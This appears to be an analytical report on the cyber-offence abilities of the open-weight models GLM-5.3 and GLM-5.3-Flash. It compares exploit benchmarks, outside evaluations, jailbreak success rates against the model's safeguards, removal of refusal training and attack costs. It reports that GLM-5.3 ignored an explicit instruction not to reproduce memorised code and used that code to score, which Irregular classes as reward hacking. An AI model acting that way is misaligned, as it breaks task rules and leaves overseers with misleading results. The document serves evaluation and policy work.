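| Triggering | Show that the flaw has an effect, for instance by causing a crash | 3 |
| Control inside the sandbox | Read and change V8's data within a walled-off area of memory | 4 |
| Control outside the sandbox | Locate, read and change memory elsewhere in the process | 5 |
| Takeover | Redirect the program and run the attacker's own code | 2 |

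The sandbox in the table is a V8 defence meant to contain the damage if someone exploits a flaw. Unlike ExploitGym, ExploitBench leaves V8's normal defences on. Automatic checks use secret values that change each time, so a model can't pass by claiming success or repeating an old answer.

The model also receives the patch that fixed the flaw, like an attacker who studies a published update and targets people who haven't installed it yet. Even full success would not give the attacker control of the whole computer. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares such an exploit to taking control of a browser tab.

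Each model gets three runs per flaw, and a capability counts if the model shows it in any of them. The score is the share of capabilities shown, averaged over the 41 flaws. If all 16 capabilities apply to every flaw, GLM-5.2 showed an average of about four per flaw, GLM-5.3 almost nine, and Mythos 5 between twelve and thirteen.

GLM-5.3's average of 54.4% is close to the 56%, or nine capabilities, that a model would score if it always achieved full control inside the sandbox but never got out. The same average could also come from a model that completes some exploits and fails early on the rest, which would be more worrying. Z.ai does not report how often GLM-5.3 ran its own code, although that figure would be more useful than the average for a decision about release. Anthropic reports it for Mythos 5, which ran its own code on more than half of the flaws.

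Lee and Brumley limit each run to 300 turns, not hours, so the speed of a company's servers doesn't affect the score. Z.ai kept this limit and the three runs, but it tested GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while Anthropic tested Mythos 5 in the simpler software that Lee and Brumley provide. The choice of software can affect the results. For example, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 13 flaws with the simple software and on 20 with OpenAI's own tool.

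Anthropic's 78.0% comes from runs in which the software prompted Mythos 5 to continue if it stopped early. This raised its average only slightly, from 10.44 capabilities per run to 10.75. None of these differences seems large enough to explain a gap of almost 24 points.

### Mythos 5 or Fable 5

The Anthropic scores on the cyber tests are for Mythos 5, although Z.ai's model card labels its column of Anthropic scores "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". Axios also writes Fable 5, while KrASIA and eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* write Mythos 5.

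Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners. Fable 5 is for the general public, and when its filters detect a cyber request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. This is the "fallback" in Z.ai's label. The filters consistently intervened in Anthropic's cyber tests, so Fable 5 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and Anthropic did not publish separate cyber scores for it. The 83.8% on CyberGym and 78% on ExploitBench are Mythos 5's scores with its safeguards off.

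The ExploitGym figures are harder to trace because Anthropic did not include that test in its June document. They probably come from its later report on Claude Opus 5. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* describes a comparison in that report between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, with limits of two and six hours. Z.ai may have chosen the Fable label because it suits the coding tests in the same column.

The wrong label obscures the fact that GLM-5.3 scored higher than the level of help an ordinary Fable 5 customer would have got. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while that customer would have got about the level of Opus 4.8, which scored 40%. Z.ai's model was still behind the one that Anthropic reserved for vetted partners. By publishing the weights, Z.ai would give the public more help with exploits than Anthropic had been willing to provide through Fable 5.

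### How far the skills were "emergent"

According to The AI Wire's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3* (2026), a summary of the launch post, Z.ai added data on finding vulnerabilities to the training, so the company had aimed for the higher CyberGym score. GLM-5.3's gains were therefore only partly emergent, a term researchers usually use for abilities that appear without the developer having trained the model for them.

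The word fits the exploitation skills better, since their growth surprised Z.ai. But the two kinds of skill overlap, so Z.ai could have foreseen that the security training would improve exploitation somewhat, even if it couldn't have foreseen how much.

Z.ai's scores support its statement that the model improved most in the later stages. Odds, the number of successes for each failure, allow a fairer comparison than percentages because GLM-5.2 already solved most of CyberGym, which left little room to improve, but almost none of ExploitGym. The odds rose from 3.4 to 5.5 on CyberGym, a factor of 1.6, and by a factor of 3.7 on ExploitGym with the six-hour limit. The ratio of captured to missed capabilities on ExploitBench also rose by a factor of about 3.7.

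General training plausibly produced much of this. Anthropic says it did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and attributes the model's cyber skills to general improvement. thezvi notes that Opus 5 nevertheless came close to Mythos 5 on both exploit benchmarks. Z.ai could settle the question for GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 the same additional training without the security data and comparing the results, but the model card contains no such experiment. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether leaving out security tasks would prevent these skills or whether any sufficiently good programming model would have them.

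### The field trial

Benchmarks use known flaws. Z.ai also worked with Chinese security teams to look for new ones, and at launch it reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Axios lists the Linux kernel and projects from VMware and Apache among those affected. These findings are more direct evidence of practical use than CyberGym results, because nobody could have given the model a description of an undiscovered flaw.

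The figures are weaker evidence of what GLM-5.3 itself can do. Axios reports that Z.ai credits "GLM models" in general, so earlier versions may have found some of the flaws. Z.ai's public register of findings, which noze examined on 18 August, lists the organisations that submitted them. Clouditera Security submitted 1,364, or 56%. Tsinghua University's NASP laboratory submitted 325, Nankai University's AOSP laboratory 212 and the security firm nsfocus 205. These teams have their own tools and expertise, and the published figures don't separate their contribution from the model's.

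Experts reviewed the findings before Z.ai counted them, according to The AI Wire. This is an important safeguard, but the summary omits what evidence the reviewers required, such as a reproducible crash, and how many candidates they rejected. The rejection rate would show how much human work each valid finding took.

Outsiders can check only a small part of the total. On 18 August the register listed 53 findings as disclosed and 2,383 as under embargo, meaning Z.ai was withholding the details. Embargoes are normal for unrepaired flaws, but they make some of the more striking figures impossible to verify. For example, The AI Wire reports that the flaws had gone undiscovered for 26.6 years on average and that the oldest dated from 1981. That average would put the typical flaw's origin at about 2000, which is surprisingly early for a collection of 269 projects.

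Z.ai's sources also differ on the severity of the 1,097 more serious findings. The AI Wire's summary of the launch post describes them as "medium-to-high severity", while noze reports that the register lists them as critical and high. The usual scale runs from low through medium and high to critical. The register's labels would therefore put 45% of all the findings in the top two categories, while the launch post's label would mean that an unknown number of the 1,097 were only of medium severity.

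The register is probably the better guide because it classifies the findings themselves, and Axios' report of more than 1,000 critical and high-severity flaws is consistent with it. A loose translation could explain the wording of the launch post. However, the labels are Z.ai's own, and outsiders mostly cannot examine the flaws.

Repairs and identifiers issued by other organisations would provide stronger confirmation. Anthropic (2026) publishes counts of both for its search for flaws in open-source software. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 projects. Those vulnerabilities had received 733 official identifiers, and Anthropic knew of repairs for 629 of the 5,087, about one in eight.

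## Outside tests of GLM-5.3 and its safeguards

Four outside organisations published tests of GLM-5.3 in the eleven weeks after its launch. CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models, published on 17 September and Anthropic on 29 September. The security research firm Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute published at the end of October. The four organisations' results largely support Z.ai's capability scores, but they give little evidence that the safeguards in the released weights would stop an attacker.

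### The starting point: GLM-5.2

GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, so tests of the older model show the starting point for Z.ai's additional training. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) puts that model's cyber skills on a par with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. CAISI downloaded the public weights and ran them on its own servers. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit flaws in Chrome's V8 component, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8.

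The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how many months leading open-weight models are behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In one, the institute gave GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that usually require an expert with a decade of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

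AISI also ran GLM-5.2 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because AISI has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either the hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan.

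AISI did not predict that the gap would stay this small. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had ever measured, and GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before those jumps. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 didn't close the gap in July either. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench and did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, on any of the 41 flaws. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 three weeks after that assessment was published.

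### How often GLM-5.3 completes an exploit

CAISI found GLM-5.3 more capable at cyber tasks than any earlier open-weight model. In CAISI's test on ExploitBench, the model scored about 9.8 out of 16 points, or 61%, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI kept the best of three runs for each task. Z.ai also used three runs and had reported 54.4%, so its figure doesn't look inflated.

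Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, ran the same benchmark with one attempt per flaw. After testing GLM-5.2, it concluded on 2 October that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It then repeated the test with GLM-5.3 because other testers were reporting much stronger results.

At first GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61 points out of 16, below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The institute read the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never called the tool that runs and grades its code, so it may have written working exploits without submitting them. The institute then changed three settings at once for how the test software handled the model's reasoning, including whether the model had access to its earlier reasoning at the next step. In the new run GLM-5.3 submitted code in every task and scored 8.34 points,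 or 52.1%.

A tester who stopped after the first run would have wrongly concluded that GLM-5.3 was a step backwards. The same mistake could happen in any safety review, including Z.ai's, so a single low score is poor evidence that a model is harmless. The institute cannot tell which of the three settings made the difference.

The Japanese results also show how GLM-5.3 earned its points, which Z.ai's average alone could not show.

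| Result on the 41 flaws | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 16 | 3.37 | 5.22 | 8.34 |
| Flaws on which the model at least gained control inside V8's sandbox | 5 | 19 | 31 |
| Flaws on which it reached the top level, takeover | 0 | 1 | 8 |

GLM-5.3 used seven of the eight flaws in the bottom row to run code of its choosing, and on the eighth it controlled which instruction the program would execute next. A complete exploit earns all 16 points, so the other 34 attempts averaged just under seven points each. Even when the model didn't finish an attack, it usually made substantial progress.

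The institute estimates that the run on all 41 flaws took about 74 hours and cost $679 in usage fees, or roughly $97 for each of the seven complete exploits. A criminal group could easily afford that, but the price covers only the attack on V8. 日本時事新聞 reports the institute's warning that it ran V8 on its own, without the further barriers of a real browser, which an attacker would still have to get past. The flaws were also public, and GLM-5.3's training data may have included analyses or finished exploits for some of them. The grader checks what the submitted code achieves but not which flaw it uses, so the model may sometimes have succeeded through a different one.

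### Why 54% and 12% are both right

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic counted 50 complete exploits in 410 ExploitBench attempts, or 12%. This is consistent with Z.ai's much higher figure of 54.4%, because Z.ai also gave points for partial progress. A model that triggers a flaw and gains control inside the sandbox but never escapes it gets more than half of the points under Z.ai's method and none under Anthropic's.

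The number of tries matters too, since Z.ai's score pools three runs, whereas Anthropic's percentage is a success rate per attempt.

| Tester | How it counted | Partial-progress score | Complete exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Everything achieved in three runs | 54.4% | – |
| CAISI | Best of three runs | about 61% | – |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | One run | 52.1% | 7 of 41 (17%) |
| Anthropic | Every attempt separately | – | 50 of 410 (12%) |

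The Japanese test measured both partial progress (52%) and complete exploits (17%) in the same 41 attempts. At Anthropic's rate, 41 attempts would be expected to produce five complete exploits. The institute got seven, a difference well within the range of chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the institute, which sells no AI models, found a similar rate of complete exploits.

The average success rate of 12% per attempt gives little indication of how many of the 41 flaws GLM-5.3 can exploit. The 410 attempts work out to ten per flaw, so the 50 successes could have come from five flaws that the model exploited every time or from 25 flaws that it exploited twice each. The second pattern would help an attacker more, since someone who runs the model privately can keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

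The same distinction helps explain why Mythos Preview looks far stronger in the benchmark's original results than in Anthropic's comparison. In the original results, The Decoder reports, it reached the top level on 21 of the 41 flaws, with occasional prompts to continue. In Anthropic's comparison, it completed 56 exploits in 410 attempts, or 14%. The original results allowed three runs per flaw, so it could have reached the top level on 21 flaws with only 21 successes in 123 runs, or 17%. The true rate per run was probably higher, because Mythos Preview probably succeeded more than once on some flaws. Differences in set-up may account for the rest of the gap.

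### Whether 50 against 56 is a real difference

In Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview leads GLM-5.3 by six exploits. If each attempt were an independent trial, the difference between the two totals would have a standard error of almost ten exploits, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of six. The 95% confidence interval would run from a GLM-5.3 lead of about 13 exploits to a Mythos Preview lead of about 25.

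The attempts were not fully independent either, because ten tries at the same flaw will tend to succeed or fail together depending on how hard it is. The 410 attempts are therefore weaker evidence of how the two models would compare on other flaws than one attempt at each of 410 separate flaws would be.

The test gives no good evidence that Mythos Preview was better than GLM-5.3 at completing these exploits. It also doesn't establish that they were equally good, because a lead of 25 exploits would mean Mythos Preview succeeded about 50% more often. The comparison covers only V8, so it would not show an advantage in finding flaws or moving through a network.

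AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) gives the rounded figures, 12% and 14%, and calls the Anthropic model simply "Mythos". Readers could easily mistake this for Mythos 5, which had replaced Mythos Preview by the time Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April, but not with Mythos 5, which scored 78% for partial progress.

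### Attacks with several stages

An exploit for one program is usually only part of a break-in. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out a longer operation, using CyScenarioBench, its own set of 13 scenarios. The scenarios draw on real incidents, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). The model has to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depend on one another and recover when an approach fails.

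GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it started from a foothold in one application, reached internal services, built alternative connections through the network and coordinated work on several machines. It also repaired its own scripts when they broke.

"At least once" is a generous standard, because a model that succeeds once in twenty tries would meet it, as would one that succeeds every time. Neither Pogorelec nor AsiaOne reports how many attempts each scenario took. Failed attempts matter more in a real network, where they may alert the victim, than in a simulation, where they only use computing time.

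OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate Irregular assessment, compared with three of 13 for GLM-5.3. The gap is too large to be chance, but the two sets of scenarios were not identical, so differences in difficulty could explain some of it. GLM-5.3's result still fits Z.ai's statement at launch that the model was weaker at complete operations than at finding and checking flaws.

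### What memorised code does to the flaw-finding scores

Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 finds vulnerabilities. Researchers planted flaws in open-source code, gave the model the altered version, and reviewed the transcripts with the help of an AI agent. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer.

This works because much open-source code is in the training data. Suppose a program checks the length of a message before copying it, and a tester deletes the check. A model that was not trained on the program has to work out that the copy is now unsafe. A model that has memorized the original can give the same correct answer without working that out, by writing down the original and finding the line missing from the tester's version.

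The 80% refers to runs in which memory contributed. Pogorelec writes that in some of these, the remembered code only supported a finding the model had already reached, so GLM-5.3's scores shouldn't be cut by 80%. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.3's results are less genuine than those of its US competitors.

The chance that GLM-5.3 may remember published repairs further weakens Z.ai's description of CyberGym as a test of "vulnerability discovery". The projects in that test have since published repairs for the flaws, and Z.ai's precautions against cheating could not remove what the model remembered from training. A model that remembers the repaired code has a strong hint about where the flaw was, but it would still have to construct an input that triggers the flaw, so memory alone could not produce a score of 84.5%.

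Memorization is also unlikely to explain all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2. Both models had the same pre-training, which supplied most of their training code, yet GLM-5.2 did much worse on the exploit tests. Later training may have added more code or made GLM-5.3 better at using what it had memorized.

For some practical purposes, it doesn't matter where the model's answer comes from. Many companies run outdated copies of open-source software, and a model that remembers the repaired version could help attackers find the unfixed flaws, or help the companies find them first. The stronger claim is that GLM-5.3 can find flaws nobody knows about. Irregular's result is a reason to rely on the field trial for that claim, despite the trial's other weaknesses, because the model can't remember a fix for a flaw that nobody has discovered.

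In another set of tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular classes this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score while breaking the rules of the task. A grader who looked only at the answers would have missed it. This is also a practical problem for security teams, because a model that ignores a restriction in a test may ignore an instruction to leave a live system alone.

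### How far behind the leading US models

CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading US systems by about four months, according to AsiaOne. For GLM-5.2, CAISI made such estimates by combining several benchmarks into a single skill score, based on which tasks a model solved and how hard those tasks were for other models. It then looked for the US models that had reached the same score. A model that scores 400 points higher on this scale has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

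Four months before GLM-5.3's launch was mid-April, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both came out that month. CAISI's estimate therefore agrees with Anthropic's finding, reached by a different method, that GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview nearly tied. The estimate also resolves the question AISI left open in July. The April 2026 jump did reach an open-weight model, and it took about as long as earlier, smaller advances had.

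Other estimates of the lag are longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI. The index also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, but places it level with the closed models of six or seven months earlier. The date Barry counted from may explain part of the disagreement. If it was mid-October, when Epoch AI published its figure, the closed models date from March or April, which would be close to CAISI's result. If it was GLM-5.3's launch in August, they date from January or February, before Mythos Preview, and the two estimates do differ.

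The lag probably also depends on the kind of task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was further behind on AISI's simulated network than on short tasks. According to Irregular, GLM-5.3's results are part of a progression that it first saw in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. An open-weight model may therefore catch up sooner at building single exploits than at running a whole attack.

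### What the safety review changed in the released weights

Z.ai could have used its two-week review to change GLM-5.3's weights so that the model was less able to build exploits or more likely to refuse. The outside scores suggest that Z.ai did not substantially reduce the model's ability, since they fall on either side of the 54.4% it reported at launch, before the review. The Japanese institute measured 52%, using a single run per flaw, and CAISI measured 61%.

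The refusals can be compared with those of GLM-5.2. CAISI gave that model 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. Well-known tricks for getting around refusals did not help much and often made the answers less detailed. But the model refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building an exploit without any stated bad intention. CAISI concluded that the safeguards did not fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when the request did not sound malicious. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either.

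Irregular's test suggests that GLM-5.3 kept this pattern. Irregular tested the version that Z.ai officially released after the review, and the model refused none of the 13 attack scenarios. The tasks were different from CAISI's, so the two results are not a controlled comparison. Still, the lack of refusals makes it unlikely that Z.ai had made the model noticeably more cautious about offensive work.

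Z.ai may not have wanted the model to refuse such tasks. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that the company designed its safeguards to distinguish harmful activity from legitimate uses such as fixing bugs, teaching and authorised security testing. A simulated attack looks much like authorised testing, and a model that refused it would also be less useful to the defenders Z.ai hoped to reach. But the model has to rely on the user's word about what is authorised, so trained refusals mainly catch people who say they intend harm.

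Anthropic tested how well GLM-5.3's refusals held up against someone trying to get around them. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of cases. Even at 64%, an attacker who failed once would probably succeed on the second or third try. The same techniques did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic has an interest in this result. It sells models that compete with Z.ai's, and it limits its most capable cyber model to selected partners, a policy supported by a finding that unrestricted release is dangerous. The comparison with Claude is also a somewhat unfair measure of how carefully each company trained its model. The publicly available Claude models run with filters that a downloaded model lacks, so part of the difference Anthropic measured comes from hosting a model rather than publishing it.

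Other testers have confirmed much of what Anthropic found about GLM-5.3's abilities. CAISI and the Japanese institute both measured high exploit scores, and Irregular independently found that the model could carry out attacks. The support for Anthropic's findings on safeguards is less direct. Irregular encountered no refusals, and CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are also consistent with Anthropic's findings, but the figures of 64% and 100% come only from Anthropic. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 moderately resistant to public jailbreaks. Anthropic may have used more effective techniques or different kinds of request, or GLM-5.3 may be easier to jailbreak than GLM-5.2.

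A direct test of the review would give the same requests to the version of GLM-5.3 that Z.ai served on 14 August and to the weights it published on 28 August, but none of the reported results makes that comparison. The hosted service also screened and monitored use of the model, so only Z.ai could cleanly separate a change in the weights from a change in those systems. Based on the outside evidence, the review may have improved Z.ai's own service, but it left the downloadable model highly capable and compliant with requests for offensive work.

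### How long trained refusals last

All the tests above measure how the unaltered model responds to users' requests. Someone who holds the weights can also alter the model, which might remove even much stronger refusals. AISI writes that refusal training is often easy to reverse for anyone with access to the weights. CAISI warns that methods exist for removing refusals from open-weight models, and that its results therefore show only the minimum extent to which people could misuse GLM-5.2.

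CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, so it did not measure how much effort removing them takes or whether doing so makes the model less capable. A model of this size needs expensive hardware even to run, and changing it may need more. But one capable group could make the changes and share the altered model, since nothing prevents redistribution and Z.ai's licence explicitly allows it.

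The safeguards on the models AISI tested barely interfered with its cyber evaluations, so an attacker would hardly need to remove them by retraining. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

A bypass that works on the August release of GLM-5.3 will keep working on every copy, because Z.ai cannot update them. AISI writes that no current approach guarantees safety, but that several measures in training, safeguarding, auditing and access could reduce the risk considerably, especially when combined.

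A developer could in principle leave a dangerous skill out of a model, so that attackers have less to unlock. That would be difficult for GLM-5.3, because the ability to find and confirm flaws was one of its main selling points and overlaps with the ability to exploit them. Z.ai could have tried to train away only the ability to exploit flaws, but the scores outsiders measured after the release show no sign that it did.

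## The evidence on what GLM-5.3-Flash can do and what it costs

Flash costs roughly a tenth as much as GLM-5.3 and is nearly as good at coding and office work, so Z.ai's silence about its risks matters. Outsiders have published very little about its cyber skills, but in one experiment it built a working attack on Chrome from flaws that were already public.

### Scores on the tests both models took

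The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations of economically useful work into one index. Flash scores 57, according to Z.ai's documentation page *GLM-5.3-Flash*, and the full model scores 60, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Claude Opus 5 scores 63. The other scores in the table are Z.ai's own.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Flash | GLM-5.3 | Share of GLM-5.3's gain that Flash matches |
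|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 53 | 57 | 60 | 57% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 63.4 | 66.9 | 83% |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 81.0 | 84.3 | 88.2 | 46% |
| AutomationBench (multi-step agent tasks) | 26.2 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 103% |
| Z.ai Code Bench | about 23 | 29.0 | 34.5 | about 52% |

GLM-5.2's figure on Code Bench, Z.ai's in-house programming test, follows from the company's statement that GLM-5.3 improved on it by 50%.

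GLM-5.2 is a useful reference point because outsiders had been able to download it since June, and Flash could add to the risk only where it was better than the open models people already had. On these tests, Flash achieves between about half and all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2. Its 0.6-point lead on AutomationBench is too small to mean much.

Flash's smaller size does not seem to have hurt its pre-training results much either. Z.ai reports that Flash's base model was competitive on most benchmarks with the base model of GLM-5, which is more than twice as large.

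None of this measures security skills. Z.ai does not appear to have published any cyber scores for Flash, although it published three for GLM-5.3 less than two weeks earlier.

### From coding skill to exploits

Coding scores are some evidence about exploitation because both tasks require the model to read unfamiliar code, form a theory about how it behaves, run something to check the theory and keep going when it fails. If Flash closed the same share of the gap between GLM-5.2 (24.4%) and GLM-5.3 (54.4%) on ExploitBench as on the tests above, it would score between about 38% and 54%.

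That estimate is fragile, because a model's exploitation skills can improve much faster than its coding. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base, yet the odds of success rose by a factor of about 3.7 on both exploit tests, compared with 2.4 on DeepSWE, 2.6 on AutomationBench and 1.8 on Terminal Bench 2.1. The exception is Terminal Bench 3.0, a harder version of the command-line test, where the score rose from 4.6% to 28.3%, an eightfold rise in the odds. Z.ai's launch chart for Flash omits that test, so Flash may be further behind on long, difficult jobs than the shared scores suggest.

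Other developers' models show how weak the connection is. Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* includes scores for two such models that code about as well as Flash or somewhat better.

| Model | DeepSWE | Terminal Bench 2.1 | ExploitBench | ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 66.9 | 88.2 | 54.4% | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 67.5 | 88.3 | 32.2% | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.0 | 85.0 | 40.0% | 120 |
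| Flash | 63.4 | 84.3 | – | – |

Kimi K3 equals GLM-5.3 at coding but is far behind it at exploitation. Claude Opus 4.8 is worse than Kimi K3 at coding but better at writing exploits. Kimi K3 failed some ExploitGym tasks because its output is slow and the test has a time limit, but the models rank in the same order on ExploitBench, which limits turns instead. Judging by its coding scores alone, Flash's exploitation ability could therefore be anywhere from Kimi K3's level to GLM-5.3's.

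A better guess would require knowing how Z.ai trained Flash. Flash would likely have security skills similar to GLM-5.3's if the company reused the security tasks from that model's training, but might be more like Kimi K3 if it left them out. Flash's documentation describes training in building interfaces and checking its own visual output, but doesn't mention security training. If GLM-5.3's skills came mostly from reinforcement learning in general, as KrASIA's account suggests, leaving out the security tasks might not have made Flash's security skills much weaker.

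Security skills do not all improve together either. In *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, the security company Semgrep tested models on one class of flaw, which lets a website's user reach someone else's data by changing an identifier in the request. GLM-5.3 found 13.9% of these flaws and GLM-5.2 found 16.0%. The difference is small and may be chance, but GLM-5.3 showed no sign of the large improvement it made in exploiting memory errors. Even a cyber score for Flash would apply only to the kind of work it measured.

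### The $20.40 attack on Chrome

The only outside cyber test of Flash published so far appears to be an experiment that Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic ran alongside their study of GLM-5.3. Antipov (2026), in *Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия*, reports that a researcher gave Flash information about two known vulnerabilities, one of them in Chrome. Flash combined exploits for the two into an attack that worked reliably. The researcher spent about 20 minutes and the model ran for eight hours. The estimated cost was $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices.

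Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026), a machine-written summary, says that Flash assembled a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 but omits that the flaws were already known. Readers could wrongly conclude that Flash discovered a way into an up-to-date browser. The full GLM-5.3 model came closer to doing so in the same study. According to Antipov, it was given only a copy of a popular browser, and within a day it found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. Antipov reports no such result for Flash.

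Known flaws are still useful to attackers because many people install updates late, and sometimes the update isn't out yet. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working exploits, using about $1,000 of computing. Flash had an easier task in Anthropic's experiment because the researcher told it about the flaws, but an attacker could get the same information from a published security notice.

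Antipov does not report how many attempts the researcher made, which affects the price more than anything else. If Flash succeeded the first time, $20.40 is a fair estimate of what an attacker would pay. If the figure covers one successful run after nine failures of similar length, the real cost was about $200. It is also unclear what the 20 minutes of human attention involved. Typing a few instructions would take little skill, but an expert could have contributed a good deal in that time by noticing that the model was on the wrong track.

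The result also doesn't give a success rate to compare with GLM-5.3's 50 complete exploits in 410 ExploitBench attempts. It suggests that Flash is ahead of GLM-5.2, which Antipov lists with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash among models that scored near zero in Anthropic's tests of complete exploits. The evidence for this is only modest, because Flash succeeded once, on a different task, after an unknown number of tries. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but outsiders can download Flash and repeat the experiment, so an exaggerated result would be fairly easy to expose.

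For comparison, in April 2026 a researcher used Claude Opus to build a chain of exploits against an outdated version of Chrome's underlying software inside the chat program Discord. VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* puts the cost at about $2,283, with 20 hours of human guidance. Flash needed about 1% of the money and a sixtieth of the human time. The flaws and targets were different, so some of the difference may be because Flash's problem was easier.

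### What the same work costs on each model

Companies that host models charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Doubleword, an independent hosting company, lists Flash at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens on its page *GLM-5.3-Flash*. Z.ai charges $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 therefore costs 9.3 times as much for input and 8.8 times as much for output, or about nine times as much for the same mix of tokens.

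If an agent reads 100 million tokens and writes two million during a long job, Flash would cost $16 ($15 for input and $1 for output), while GLM-5.3 would cost $148.80 ($140 for input and $8.80 for output). Input accounts for most of the cost because an agent usually sends the record of its work back to the model at every step.

However, Z.ai charges only $0.26 per million tokens for input that GLM-5.3 has recently processed and still has in storage, and much of an agent's record qualifies. If 90% of the input in the example qualified, GLM-5.3 would cost about $46, less than three times Doubleword's price for Flash. Doubleword's price table has no separate rate for stored input.

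Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by measuring what it costs to run its tests. GLM-5.3 costs $0.68 per task. For Flash, 24/7 Wall St. (2026) cites Artificial Analysis's figure of $0.09, while Z.ai's documentation lists a discounted figure of $0.045. GLM-5.3 is therefore about 7.6 times as expensive as Flash without the discount and 15 times as expensive with it.

It is also unclear whether the Chrome experiment's $20.40 cost includes Z.ai's discount, because "Z.ai's API prices" could mean either price. If it does, the cost at full price would be about $41. By the index's ratios, a comparable job on GLM-5.3 would cost between $150 and $310, which a serious criminal group could also pay.

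### Why price matters when an attacker can try again

A low price matters more for exploits than for most other work, because a failed attempt costs the attacker little besides the tokens. The attacker can run the target program on their own machine, let the model try to exploit it, and check automatically whether the attempt worked. The victim sees nothing until the attacker uses a working exploit against them.

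The average cost of a successful exploit is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. If an attempt with Flash costs a ninth as much as one with GLM-5.3, Flash can succeed a ninth as often and still produce exploits at the same average cost. GLM-5.3 completed about 12% of its ExploitBench attempts in Anthropic's test, so Flash would match its average cost at a success rate of about 1.4%.

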